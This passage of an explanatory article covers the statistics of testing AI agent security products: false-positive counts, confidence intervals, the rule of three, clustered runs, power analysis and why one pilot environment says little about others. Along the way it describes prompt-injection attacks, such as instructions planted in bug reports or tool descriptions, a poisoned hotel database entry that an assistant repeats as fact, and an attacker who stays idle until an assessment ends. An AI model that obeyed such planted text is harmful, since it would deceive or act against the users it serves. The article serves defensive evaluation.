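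The run with the product off is as important for harmless tasks as for attacks. Shaw tested GPT-5.6 Terra on 52 harmless tasks and counted a "false rejection" whenever the agent didn't use all the tools a task required. There were four with no defence, which the defence can't have caused, and six with a second model checking each action. One attack in 43 succeeded with or without the checker. Two extra false rejections are too few to prove that the checker made things worse, but the test gives no sign that it helped.

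### CodeIPI's zero false positives

*CodeIPI*, a test in the public Inspect Evals collection hosted by the UK AI Security Institute, measures whether coding agents obey instructions planted in bug reports, code comments and other project files while they fix a bug. The results published in April 2026 cover five models and report "zero false positives across all models and all runs".

The test has 45 samples, of which 35 contain an injection and only 10 are harmless. An agent that refused 10% of harmless tasks would have a 35% chance of refusing none of the ten. Even an agent that refused 20%, enough to make it frustrating to use, would get a perfect score about one time in nine. Running five models gives 50 harmless runs, but they all use the same ten tasks, so they can't show how an agent would handle other harmless material that might look suspicious, such as a bug report that quotes a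 real attack.

The 0% false-positive rate also measures something narrower than a security product's false alarms. CodeIPI doesn't test a separate product. It gives the agent a prompt warning it about injections, and counts a false positive only when the agent refuses a harmless task, not when it tries and fails. GPT-4o mini completed 44.4% of all the tasks, but its false-positive rate was 0%. CodeIPI lets testers switch the warning off, but Inspect Evals published results only with it on, so readers can't tell whether the warning caused any of those failures.

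CodeIPI mostly uses programs as judges. To detect data theft, it plants unique strings in files and settings and searches for them afterwards. Five days after the date on the results, the maintainers fixed this search to also cover the text that tools return to the agent. The published figures carry the earlier version number, so they may miss some leaks among the 15 data-theft samples. If they do, the reported resistance to injections, which ranges from 68.6% to 97.1% depending on the model, would be too high.

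Harmless samples are much easier to get than realistic attacks, so a buyer needn't rely on only ten. Maria's firm could run a product for a month in a mode that records alarms without blocking anything. If the assistant takes 200 actions a day, it would take about 4,000 over 20 working days. A 1% false-positive rate would produce about 40 false alarms, few enough for someone to read them all.

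## How much a given number of runs can show

Even with a perfect judge, a campaign covers only a sample of the possible attacks, so a second campaign of the same size would produce a somewhat different rate. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports six small tests, each run three times with identical settings. The standard deviation of the attack success rate across repeats averaged 7.1 percentage points. In one test, attacks on the most vulnerable model, Qwen3-8B, succeeded 53.3% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points. Results of 40%, 60% and 60% would give those figures.

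A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If many testers repeated the same campaign and each calculated a 95% interval using a suitable method, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The most common method works badly when successes are rare.

### Intervals for rare successes

The textbook method assumes that the measured rate follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, around the true rate. For n runs, the 95% interval is:

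measured rate ± 1.96 × √(measured rate × (1 − measured rate) ÷ n)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends intervals of this kind for tests of language models, which at the time seldom included any. The method is sound for a test with thousands of questions and a score of, say, 70%. But it is unreliable for rates near zero, which is where the attack success rate should be for a good security product. If no attack succeeds, the measured rate is 0%, the term under the square root is zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty that no attack could ever work.

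In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the method on simulated results with known true rates. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell curve for large samples.) With 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over true rates from 0% to 100%, and the method does much worse near the ends. If the true rate is 1%, a campaign of 100 runs has a 37% chance of no successes, in which case the interval misses the true rate.

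Two other intervals avoid this problem. The Wilson interval considers every possible true rate and keeps those that lie close enough to the measured one, using the spread that each possible rate would produce. With z = 1.96 and a measured rate of p, its ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, replaces the bell curve with the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of successes. It excludes a possible true rate only if, at that rate, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the measured one, in the same direction, would be below 2.5%.

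The table compares the three methods for a campaign of 400 runs, the same size as the one at Maria's firm. For now, we assume the runs are independent.

| Successful attacks | Normal interval | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 400 | 0.0% to 2.0% | 0.4% to 2.5% | 0.3% to 2.5% |
| 1 of 400 | −0.2% to 0.7% | 0.0% to 1.4% | 0.0% to 1.4% |
| 0 of 400 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.0% | 0% to 0.9% |

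Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, or a similar Bayesian one, because the exact interval is usually wider than it needs to be. A buyer might still choose the exact interval, since it is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time and too much caution does little harm here.

The choice between the Wilson and normal intervals hardly matters when the measured rate is far from both 0% and 100%. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini used up all its allotted turns in 72 of 100 attacks on the same target, with a Wilson interval of 62.5% to 79.9%. The normal formula would give 63.2% to 80.8%. With only one, two or three successes, however, the lower end of the normal interval falls below zero, even in a million runs.

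### The rule of three

When no attack succeeds, a reader can work out an upper bound in her head. If each attack has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

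p ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Runs, all without a success | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.7% | 75% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 400 | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

If the true rate were higher than the bound, a campaign would have less than a 5% chance of producing no successes. The bound for 400 runs is lower than the 0.9% in the earlier table because it is one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper limit is about 3.7 ÷ n when there are no successes.

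The rule also applies to false alarms. The agents refused none of CodeIPI's ten harmless tasks, but ten tasks are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 26%.

### PacketViper's four runs

In June 2026 the security company PacketViper announced that its product had stopped AI-driven attacks on a mixed office and industrial network. Its *Full Stack AMTD Contains Autonomous AI-Augmented Red Team Agents* (2026) describes four runs against systems for power, water, fuel and ventilation, and states that "all four runs were fully neutralized". The product isn't an AI security product, because it guards a network rather than an AI agent, but the same arithmetic applies.

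With four runs and no successes, the exact upper bound is 53%. A product that failed half the time would still have a 1 in 16 chance of stopping all four attacks. The two-sided interval goes up to 60%. The rule of three gives 75%, but it is inaccurate for so few runs. The release doesn't say how the runs were divided among the four systems. If there was one run for each, the evidence about the water system is a single stopped attack, for which the upper bound is 95%.

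Four failures can also have causes unrelated to the defence. *VAST* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out attacks, warns that a result of 0 out of 4 on its hardest tasks may reflect a tight budget or unclear instructions as well as a small sample. In its release, PacketViper doesn't say how long the attackers had or whether they could succeed with the product switched off.

Even if each run contained many hostile commands, they don't count as separate tests because they depend on one another, like the 17 million "offensive actions" in Armadin's exercise. The company could make a better case by explaining how the product works. If it blocks every command that isn't on an approved list, an engineer can check the list and the code instead of relying on four runs. PacketViper offers its test documentation on request, and a buyer should ask for it.

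The release also claims "zero false positives on legitimate traffic" without stating how much traffic that was, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on the false positive rate.

### Sixty scenarios and 1,200 runs

The calculations so far have treated every run as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose testers run 60 scenarios 20 times each, and no attack succeeds. With 0 successes in 1,200 runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.25% on the attack success rate. But if the product handles a scenario well, the attack will probably fail in all 20 runs, and the last 19 add little to what the testers learned from the first.

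In the earlier case, attacks work half the time in the weakest 2% of scenarios and never in the rest, so they succeed 1% of the time on average. Testers who pick 60 scenarios at random have a 30% chance of picking no weak ones, in which case all 1,200 runs will fail. If the runs were independent and each had a 1% chance of success, the chance of 1,200 failures would be about six in a million.

Statisticians call a group of related results a cluster. They measure the relatedness with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if every run of a scenario ends the same way. With m runs per scenario, the variance of the measured rate (the square of its standard error) is larger than it would be for independent runs by a factor called the design effect:

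design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If each scenario is run m times and the results of any two of those runs have correlation ρ, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If the m runs were independent, the variance of their total would be m times the variance of one run. For each run, correlation adds ρ times that variance for each of the other m − 1 runs, which multiplies the variance of the total by the design effect. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative.

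| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs | Upper bound with no successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,200 | 0.25% |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 114 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 20 | 60 | 4.9% |

The bottom row counts only scenarios. Combining the design effect with the rule of three is an approximation, but it works well in the example with weak scenarios, where ρ is about 0.5. If none of the 60 tested scenarios is weak, the upper bound on the share of weak scenarios is 4.9%. Attacks on weak scenarios succeed half the time, so the upper bound on the success rate is about 2.4%, close to the 2.6% in the table.

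The same 1,200 results are therefore compatible with bounds that differ by a factor of 20, and the testers can't tell from the results which is right. To estimate ρ, they would have to compare the variation between scenarios with the variation within them, but there is no variation when every run fails. They can take a value of ρ from an earlier campaign or from the runs with the product off, though the product may change it. Otherwise, the safest course is to report the 4.9% bound.

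### How large ρ is in practice

The value of ρ varies widely between tests. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured it in two capability tests, neither of which involved attacks. It was about 0.74 for maths problems written from shared templates, with only the names and numbers changed, and about 0.037 for programming tasks from the same software project. Payloads that reword one trick are more like the maths problems, but the same figure may not apply to them.

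When Qiu took 100 maths problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points. When he took 100 problems from only ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. Resampling whole templates from the test, a common way to estimate the extra uncertainty, raised this share to 85%. It was still short of 95% because ten templates are too few to show how much templates differ. Widening the intervals with a ρ from separate pilot data raised the share to 93%.

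A small ρ can still matter if each scenario has many runs. In Anthropic's computer-use test of Claude Opus 5, all of the roughly 15 successes in 2,800 attempts came from one of the 14 scenarios, which implies a ρ of about 0.07. With 200 attempts per scenario, the design effect is about 15, so the 2,800 attempts give about as much information as 190 independent ones. This estimate is rough because it depends on the one scenario where attacks succeeded.

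Miller advises reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions. He found that the correct standard error for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, was three times the ordinary one. *GRAD* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, includes a similar warning with its test of an undefended agent. The researchers made 70 attack runs on 35 user tasks, and one attack succeeded. The success rate is 1.4% per run, with a Wilson interval of 0.3% to 7.7%, or 2.9% per task, with an interval of 0.5% to 14.5%.

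Some researchers reduce each scenario to a single result. *ClawSafety* (2026) ran 120 cases three times on each of seven models, for a total of 2,520 runs, and counted whichever outcome occurred at least twice for each case. This avoids overstating the sample size, which is 120 per model. It also changes the rate, because an attack that works 10% of the time will succeed in at least two of three runs only 2.8% of the time. Keeping the average for each scenario is better for a security test.

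### Is the claim about these scenarios or others like them?

A vendor could object that dividing the 1,200 runs by ten or 20 throws away evidence, and for one kind of claim the vendor would be right. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical guidance, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" (performance on the questions in a test) from "generalized accuracy" (performance on the wider population of similar questions).

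The bound of 0.25% is correct if the claim covers only the 60 scenarios in the campaign, where each new run adds information. If the claim extends to other scenarios of the same kind, the number of scenarios limits what the testers can know. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly on a fixed set of questions but not in the wider population of questions. A buyer nearly always wants the wider claim, because attackers won't limit themselves to the vendor's 60 scenarios.

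The distinction also affects how testers should allocate a limited number of runs. The table below shows different ways to divide 1,200 runs, assuming ρ = 0.5 and no successes.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Equivalent independent runs | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 114 | 2.6% |
| 240 | 5 | 400 | 0.75% |
| 600 | 2 | 800 | 0.37% |
| 1,200 | 1 | 1,200 | 0.25% |

More scenarios are better for estimating the average rate, provided they are really different. Maria's 40 scenarios combine eight requests with five goals, so even these are related. Repeated runs are still needed to find out what an attacker can achieve in ten tries.

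Miller advises against changing the model's temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour that the test is supposed to measure. An attack that works one time in ten at the customer's setting might never work at temperature zero, where the model gives nearly the same answer every time and one run can seem to be enough.

### How many runs a claim needs

The rule of three can also be used to work out how many runs a claim requires. To support the claim that attacks succeed less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 independent runs without a success, and for less than 0.1% they need about 3,000. A single success among the 3,000 raises the upper bound to 0.16%, so a vendor who hopes to claim a rate below 0.1% should plan for more runs.

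Comparing two products takes more runs than most people expect. The usual calculation needs a standard for significance and a level of power. Power is the chance that the test will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. With the customary 5% significance level and 80% power, and a separate set of payloads for each product, the number of runs per product is:

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

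Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)² before rounding, from the significance level and the power.

| True success rates | Runs needed per product |
|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | about 200 |
| 8% and 3% | about 320 |
| 2% and 1% | about 2,300 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | about 23,500 |

In every row except the second, one product lets through twice as many attacks as the other. The better both products are, the harder it is to tell them apart, because most attacks fail against either one. If the true rates are 2% and 1%, a test with 400 runs per product would detect the difference only about one time in five. A finding of "no significant difference" from such a test is weak evidence that the products perform equally well. The run counts in the table assume independent runs, so testers who repeat scenarios have to multiply them by the design effect.

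Official guidance is moving towards this kind of planning. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, was written on behalf of nine countries and the European Union. It tells evaluators to consider the variety of test items and to use power analysis to judge whether there are enough of them. A draft NIST guide to benchmark tests recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, according to ExecutiveGov. But *Best Practice* doesn't cover red-team testing, so a vendor can't claim to have followed it in a red-team campaign, and buyers have to ask for the intervals themselves.

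### Using the same payloads on both products

Testers can often manage with fewer runs if they send the same payloads to both products, because this removes differences between payload sets as a source of error. Some payloads fail against every product, and a few might beat any of them. If each product faces a different set, one may look worse only because it received more of the strong payloads.

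For a paired test, the only informative payloads are those that beat one product and not the other. Let b be the share that beats only the first product and c the share that beats only the second. The number of payloads needed is then:

n = 7.85 × (b + c − (b − c)²) ÷ (b − c)²

Take the products with success rates of 2% and 1% again. The saving depends on how much their failures overlap.

| Payloads that beat the better product | b | c | Payloads needed |
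|---|---|---|---|
| All of them also beat the other | 1.0% | 0% | about 780 |
| Half of them also beat the other | 1.5% | 0.5% | about 1,560 |
| None of them beat the other | 2.0% | 1.0% | about 2,350 |

Pairing cuts the number of runs needed by two-thirds at best, and saves nothing if the products fail on entirely different payloads. Miller calls the reduction "free", since models tend to do badly on the same questions. Security products built on similar filters may well share weaknesses too, but a filter and an action checker might not.

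Pairing can't remove the variation between runs of the same payload. An attack that works half the time will often succeed against one of two identical products and fail against the other. Running each payload several times on both products and comparing the averages reduces this noise. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, the smallest difference the test could reliably detect fell from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points when each model answered every question ten times instead of once.

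The analysis has to use the pairs as well. A reader can't calculate b and c from a report that gives only the two totals, such as 46 successes and 23. When there are few pairs, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing, because the standard intervals were again too narrow in their simulations.

### Attacks after the test

A confidence interval applies only to the population of attacks the testers sampled. More runs make it narrower but don't extend it to other attacks. In NIST's tests on AgentDojo, a million independent runs of the best previously known attack would have given an interval of about 10.9% to 11.1%, but the newly developed attack would still have succeeded 81% of the time. An interval from one environment also doesn't account for differences between environments.

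Attackers can also take the test itself into account. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers an attacker who has access to a system while it is being assessed but does nothing until it passes. During the assessment, the evaluator sees exactly what she would see if there were no attacker. Whatever statistical test she uses, the system is as likely to pass as an unattacked one. If nobody checks the system afterwards, the expected number of additional harmful events is at least:

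H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

H is the number of tasks the system performs after it passes. The chance of a harmful event in each task is v with the attack and p without it, and 1 − γ is the minimum chance that the evaluator passes an unattacked system. For example, if the evaluator passes 95% of unattacked systems, and the attack causes a harmful event in half of tasks while none happen without it, the attacker can expect 475 successes in the next 1,000 tasks. The formula doesn't include the number of runs in the assessment, so a longer test can't reduce the 475 unless it also makes unattacked systems less likely to pass.

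Singh tried this on AgentDojo's banking tasks with an agent running GPT-4.1 mini. The agent passed all 48 assessments, which correctly measured how it behaved when nobody was attacking it. He then continued each assessment with four more tasks, once with the attack switched on and once without it. The attacker's goal was achieved in 96 of 192 tasks with the attack and in none of the 191 completed tasks without it.

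The attacker in this argument needs access throughout and some way of knowing when the assessment is over. Someone who emails Maria's assistant has an easier job, since he can wait until the testers finish. But the argument doesn't imply that his attack will work, which depends on v. If the product stops his best payload as reliably as it stopped the testers' payloads, v will be low. The danger is that he has a payload the testers never tried, because their results contain no information about it.

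Singh proposes continuing to monitor the agent after the assessment and withdrawing approval if harmful events become too frequent. In another experiment, he gave an agent 24 tasks and let the attacker see the monitor's rule and its current reading. The monitor reduced the average number of harmful events from 12 to 3.81, partly because it stopped the agent, which completed only about half of its tasks. Per task performed, the rate fell from 50% to about 31%. The method also requires someone to recognise harmful events reliably and soon enough to act, which is harder in a real mailbox than in a simulated bank. The monitor raised no false alarms in 48 trials without an attack, for which the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 6% on the false-alarm rate.

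## Why one pilot environment says little about the next

A pilot measures the attack success rate (ASR) in one environment. The true ASR, meaning the rate a campaign would settle on if it never ended, differs from one environment to another. More runs in the pilot only bring the measured rate closer to that environment's true rate. The head of IT at the hospital read that a gateway had blocked 99% of attacks in a pilot at a professional-services firm, and she assumed it would do about as well for her. But however long that pilot lasted, it couldn't show how far the hospital's rate might be from the firm's.

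The only disputable claim here is that true rates differ between environments, since the rest is arithmetic. If the gateway performed identically everywhere, one long pilot would be enough for every customer. Allcott notes in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015) that anyone who applies one site's result to another is assuming identical performance, knowingly or not, and that this assumption is rarely plausible.

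### What differs, and how it changes the rate

A newer model usually resists more attacks, but how much more depends on where untrusted text enters the agent. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, tested 13 models in AgentDojo's four simulated environments. They put the same payload either in the text a tool returned or in the tool's description, which tells the model what the tool does. Attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 54.9% of the time through tool results and 6.8% through descriptions. For the later GPT-5.4, the figures were 0% and 29.4%. A customer who upgraded from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 would be much safer if attackers could plant text only in web pages and emails, but less safe if they could write a tool's description. Moving the payload changed which model was more resistant in 35 of the 78 pairs of models.

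How well a defence worked also depended on the entry point. With three models in the banking environment, repeating the user's request to the agent lowered the ASR from 18.1% to 10.4% for payloads in tool results, but for payloads in descriptions the ASR went from 51.1% to 54.6%. A filter that withheld tools from the agent stopped both kinds of attack completely, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent finished from 64.6% to 27.1%.

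The set of tools matters because an agent with no email tool can't be made to send email. The order in which the tools are listed can also matter, though testers are unlikely to report it. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, changed only this order in a benchmark. Sorting the list forwards instead of backwards raised the ASR of three of the seven agents they tested, by up to 19 percentage points, because the benchmark's naming convention then put the attacker's tools first. The gap between two of the agents was 0.4 points under one order and 12.6 points under the other. A customer who installs an extra tool may reorder the list without noticing.

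Permissions change what the attacker gains when the model obeys. If Maria's assistant can draft emails but needs her to send them, a planted instruction may still lead it to write the email, but the rota stays in the drafts folder. The adversarial action rate stays the same and the ASR falls. Limits on outgoing network connections have a similar effect. NVIDIA's red team found that strict limits forced it to do everything through the agent, which slowed the testers down and made their attacks less reliable. The testers could still often get passwords and keys out through the chat window.

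Many detectors give each text a score, and the customer chooses the score above which the product blocks it. A stricter setting stops more attacks but also more legitimate work, so how strict it can be depends on the customer's ordinary traffic. Maria's firm seldom sends documents to strangers, so an action checker there can deny almost every attempt to do so. A hospital sends referral letters to outside clinics all day, so it has to relax the rule, and attackers can exploit the looser rule.

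Benchmarks can hide this problem if their ordinary tasks are too predictable. *AgentDyn* (2026) notes that defences which enforce rules throughout an agent's work have achieved almost perfect results, and asks whether anyone could deploy them in practice. One flaw it identifies in existing benchmarks is a lack of tasks where a legitimate action becomes necessary only after the agent has read something from outside. If Maria asks her assistant to deal with a supplier's email, and the supplier wants a signed form, a checker that works out permitted actions from Maria's request alone might block the reply. That mistake wouldn't show up in a benchmark where every request spells out what the agent has to do.

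### Two sources of error

A two-level model quantifies the argument. Each environment has its own true rate, and the runs in that environment give a measured rate that differs from the true one by chance.

The model works better with log-odds than with percentages. The log-odds of a rate p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and adding 1 to them multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. The scale has no lower limit, so a bell curve on it never implies a rate below zero.

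Suppose that the log-odds of the ASR follow a bell curve across environments, with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation, τ, of 1. The median environment then has an ASR of 4.7%, and 95% of environments lie between about 0.7% and 26%. Testers pick k environments at random, make n runs in each, and average the k results. The variance of their average is:

variance of the average = τ²/k + σ²/(kn)

Here σ² measures the chance variation in a single run. On the log-odds scale it equals 1 ÷ (p(1 − p)), or about 22 at the median rate. Each environment's result differs from the overall average partly because of the environment (τ²) and partly because of luck in the runs (σ²/n). Averaging k independent environments divides both parts by k, while adding runs per environment reduces only σ²/n.

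| Environments | Runs in each | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 500 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 250 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.25 |

With 2,000 runs in one environment, the standard error is 1.006, and almost all of it comes from τ. Adding 18,000 runs in the same environment lowers it only to 1.001, while spreading the original 2,000 over eight environments lowers it to 0.37. These figures treat runs as independent. If repeated scenarios cut the effective number of runs to a tenth, the standard error would be 1.05 for one environment and 0.49 for eight, so spreading the runs would still reduce it by more than half.

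A report on the single pilot wouldn't show any of this. If the testers measured 4.7% in 2,000 runs, the usual calculation would give a 95% interval of 3.9% to 5.8%. With 20,000 runs, it would be 4.5% to 5.0%. Both intervals are correct for the pilot environment, but the hospital would learn hardly anything more from the narrower one.

The value τ = 1 is an assumption. A single pilot can't test it, because estimating a spread takes at least two environments. The choice matters a lot:

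| τ | Range containing 95% of environments |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.3% to 6.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.8% to 12% |
| 1 | 0.7% to 26% |
| 2 | 0.1% to 72% |

The head of IT's mistake would be small if τ were 0.2, but values around 1 are plausible. In the tests of PROACT-Agent, the success rate of attacks on the unguarded agent ranged from 5% to 57% across four simulated environments, which implies a τ of about 1.4. This estimate is rough because there were only four environments, and the attackers' goals also differed between them.

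### An interval for the average and one for the next customer

Testing more environments gives a more precise estimate of the typical rate, but it doesn't make the environments any more alike. A confidence interval for the average estimates the rate in a typical environment. To estimate its own rate, the hospital needs a prediction interval. *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (Noma and Schwarzer, 2026) describes this as the range of true effects to expect in a future study or setting. Medical researchers use such intervals when they combine the results of separate trials.

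The variance for the prediction interval is the variance of the average plus τ², because the next environment will differ from the average as much as any other. The figures in the table hold if τ is known to be 1 and the testers' average equals the median, 4.7%.

| Evidence | 95% interval for the median rate | 95% interval for the next environment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 environment, 2,000 runs | 0.7% to 26% | 0.3% to 45% |
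| 8 environments, 250 runs each | 2.4% to 9.3% | 0.6% to 29% |
| 100 environments, 250 runs each | 3.9% to 5.8% | 0.7% to 26% |

A vendor with a hundred pilots could truthfully say that the median attack success rate is between 3.9% and 5.8%, but would be wrong to promise the next customer a rate in that range, because most environments fall outside it.

Testers also have to estimate τ. If they measured a τ of 1 in eight environments, the true value could easily be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2. The usual adjustment for this uncertainty widens the prediction interval from 0.6%–29% to about 0.4%–38%. Even that may be too narrow. According to *Frequentist performances of Bayesian prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* (2019), such intervals in medicine contain the next study's true effect less often than they should, especially when there are fewer than 20 studies. *Prediction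 intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* (2018) adds that they all assume a bell curve, which may be the wrong shape. It might well be wrong in security, for example if most customers have nearly the same rate and a few have a much higher one because of a serious security gap.

### How to divide the runs

The formula favours as many environments as possible, but each one takes work to set up. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, worked out how to divide a budget between new test problems and repeated runs of the same ones. The same rule applies to environments. The best number of runs in each is:

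n = √(σ² × cost of one environment ÷ (τ² × cost of one run))

If setting up an environment costs as much as 500 runs and τ is 1, testers should make about 105 runs in each environment. If setup costs as much as 10,000 runs, they should make about 470. A campaign of 20,000 runs in one environment is hard to justify on these grounds unless the results only need to apply to that environment.

With 105 runs and a rate near 4.7%, the testers would see about five successful attacks in a typical environment and often none in a safe one. The log-odds of zero are undefined, so the testers can't calculate log-odds for each environment and average them, and have to fit all the results together instead. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the NIST guidance that distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, describes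 models that do this and estimate how much of the variance comes from each source.

Breadth also improves tests of what agents can do. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed almost 30,000 runs from nine benchmarks in areas such as programming, web browsing and customer service. They measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a ranking of models reflects only lasting differences between them. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, rather than taking them all from one, raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Adding unlimited tasks to a single benchmark would have raised its reliability by 0.10 at most. These benchmarks rank ability and contain no attacks, so the results support the principle but can't be used to estimate τ for a security product.

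The environments also have to differ in ways that matter. Eight copies of Maria's mailbox with only the names changed would count as one environment, and the measured τ would be close to zero.

### Pilot sites are seldom random

The calculations so far assume that testers pick environments at random, but a pilot happens where a vendor and a customer both want one. There is little direct evidence of how this affects results for security products, because measuring the effect would take many comparable pilots of the same product. Allcott had that kind of evidence for a product in another field.

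The company Opower mails households a letter comparing their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggesting ways to save. By February 2013, American utilities had tested the letters in 111 randomised trials with 8.6 million households. In the first ten trials, which covered about 508,000 households, the letters cut electricity use by 1.7%. In the next 101, the average reduction was 1.26%. Although the first ten trials were all large and well run, anyone who had relied on them would have overestimated the later effect by about a third.

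The utilities that signed up early differed from later ones in ways that also changed the effect. Utilities in environmentally minded areas were more likely to sign up, and their customers responded more. Many utilities started with the households that used the most electricity and so had the most to save. Investor-owned utilities tended to wait for other people's results, and then got smaller effects. An earlier academic trial of the idea, with about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb, had found effects three to six times larger than those in the first ten programmes.

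Allcott tried to correct for the differences with detailed household data, such as heating and home size. One method overpredicted the later sites' results by 0.41 percentage points, about the same error as with no correction, and the other by 0.66 points. Whatever distinguished the early sites was mostly missing from the data. A security vendor who adjusts a pilot result for the customer's size and industry could easily have the same problem.

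The effect also varied a lot between sites in these trials, even though the letter was nearly the same everywhere. It ranged from 0.50% to 2.63%, with a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points, while the average standard error within a site was only 0.18 points. Subtracting the chance variation leaves a true standard deviation of roughly 0.4 points, about a third of the average effect. A security product, by contrast, has different settings, tools and models around it at every customer.

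The same mistake had more serious consequences in medicine. Allcott cites two large trials from the 1990s of an operation to clear the main artery in the neck. Only hospitals and surgeons with experience and low death rates could take part. After the trials went well, the number of operations nearly doubled, but patients at hospitals outside the trials died significantly more often. Drugs might have been better for some of them.

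A pilot result can be biased in either direction, so marking every result down by a third won't correct it. A firm that volunteers for a pilot may have a capable security team that has already restricted its agent. The ASR with the product on will then look very low, largely because of those restrictions. But the restrictions also leave the product fewer attacks to stop, so the measured reduction could be smaller than it would be at a careless firm.

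In the two-level model, increasing k or n does not reduce the error that comes from how pilot sites are selected. If vendors' pilot sites have log-odds 0.5 lower on average than other environments, their median ASR is 2.9% when the median elsewhere is 4.7%. A hundred pilots at such sites would estimate the 2.9% very precisely, but that figure would still be too low for other environments.

### A travel assistant for Cornwall

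Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026) reports a test of one agent. Milliman, a consulting firm, built a fictional assistant that helps people book holidays in Cornwall. DeepKeep, an Israeli company that sells protection for AI systems, attacked it through its public interface, partly with an automated agent and partly by hand. In one of the paper's nine findings, the testers steered an ordinary conversation about bookings until the assistant added a column to its hotel database.

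DeepKeep's own firewall then screened the users' messages. It blocked 94% of attacks and 4% of legitimate requests, and Milliman notes that both error rates were below the agreed limit of 10%. The paper doesn't give the number of attacks or requests. If the firewall missed 3 attacks out of 50, the 95% interval for its miss rate runs from 2% to 16%, which is too wide to show that the rate is below 10%. If it missed 60 out of 1,000, the interval runs from 5% to 8%, entirely below the limit. Readers also can't tell how many of the blocked attacks would have worked without the firewall.

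Milliman goes further than the test when it concludes that the evaluation showed an ability to mitigate several kinds of attack, including context poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data an agent relies on. In the paper's example, a hotel owner adds a false safety notice to his database entry, saying that his competitors have lost their licences. A later guest asks which hotels are available, and the assistant repeats the notice as fact. The firewall checked only what users typed, and the guest's question was innocent. Milliman makes the same point earlier in the paper, where it recommends further checks on tool calls and replies.

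Milliman doesn't say that the 94% would hold for other agents, and readers have little reason to think so. The assistant had no real customers, so its ordinary traffic was whatever the testers supplied. A travel company would get messages in several languages, with forwarded confirmations and complaints pasted in, and the 4% could change considerably. The database finding depended on a permission that many companies would never grant. If miss rates vary between environments with a τ of 1, a true miss rate of 6% in Cornwall is compatible with anything from 0.4% to 50% in the next deployment. The security company SRLabs likewise cautions against generalizing from its own account of one flawed deployment.

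### When the buyer's own environment is the only one that matters

A buyer may object that the hospital will use the gateway in only one place, and if it works there, its performance at a law firm or a bank doesn't matter.

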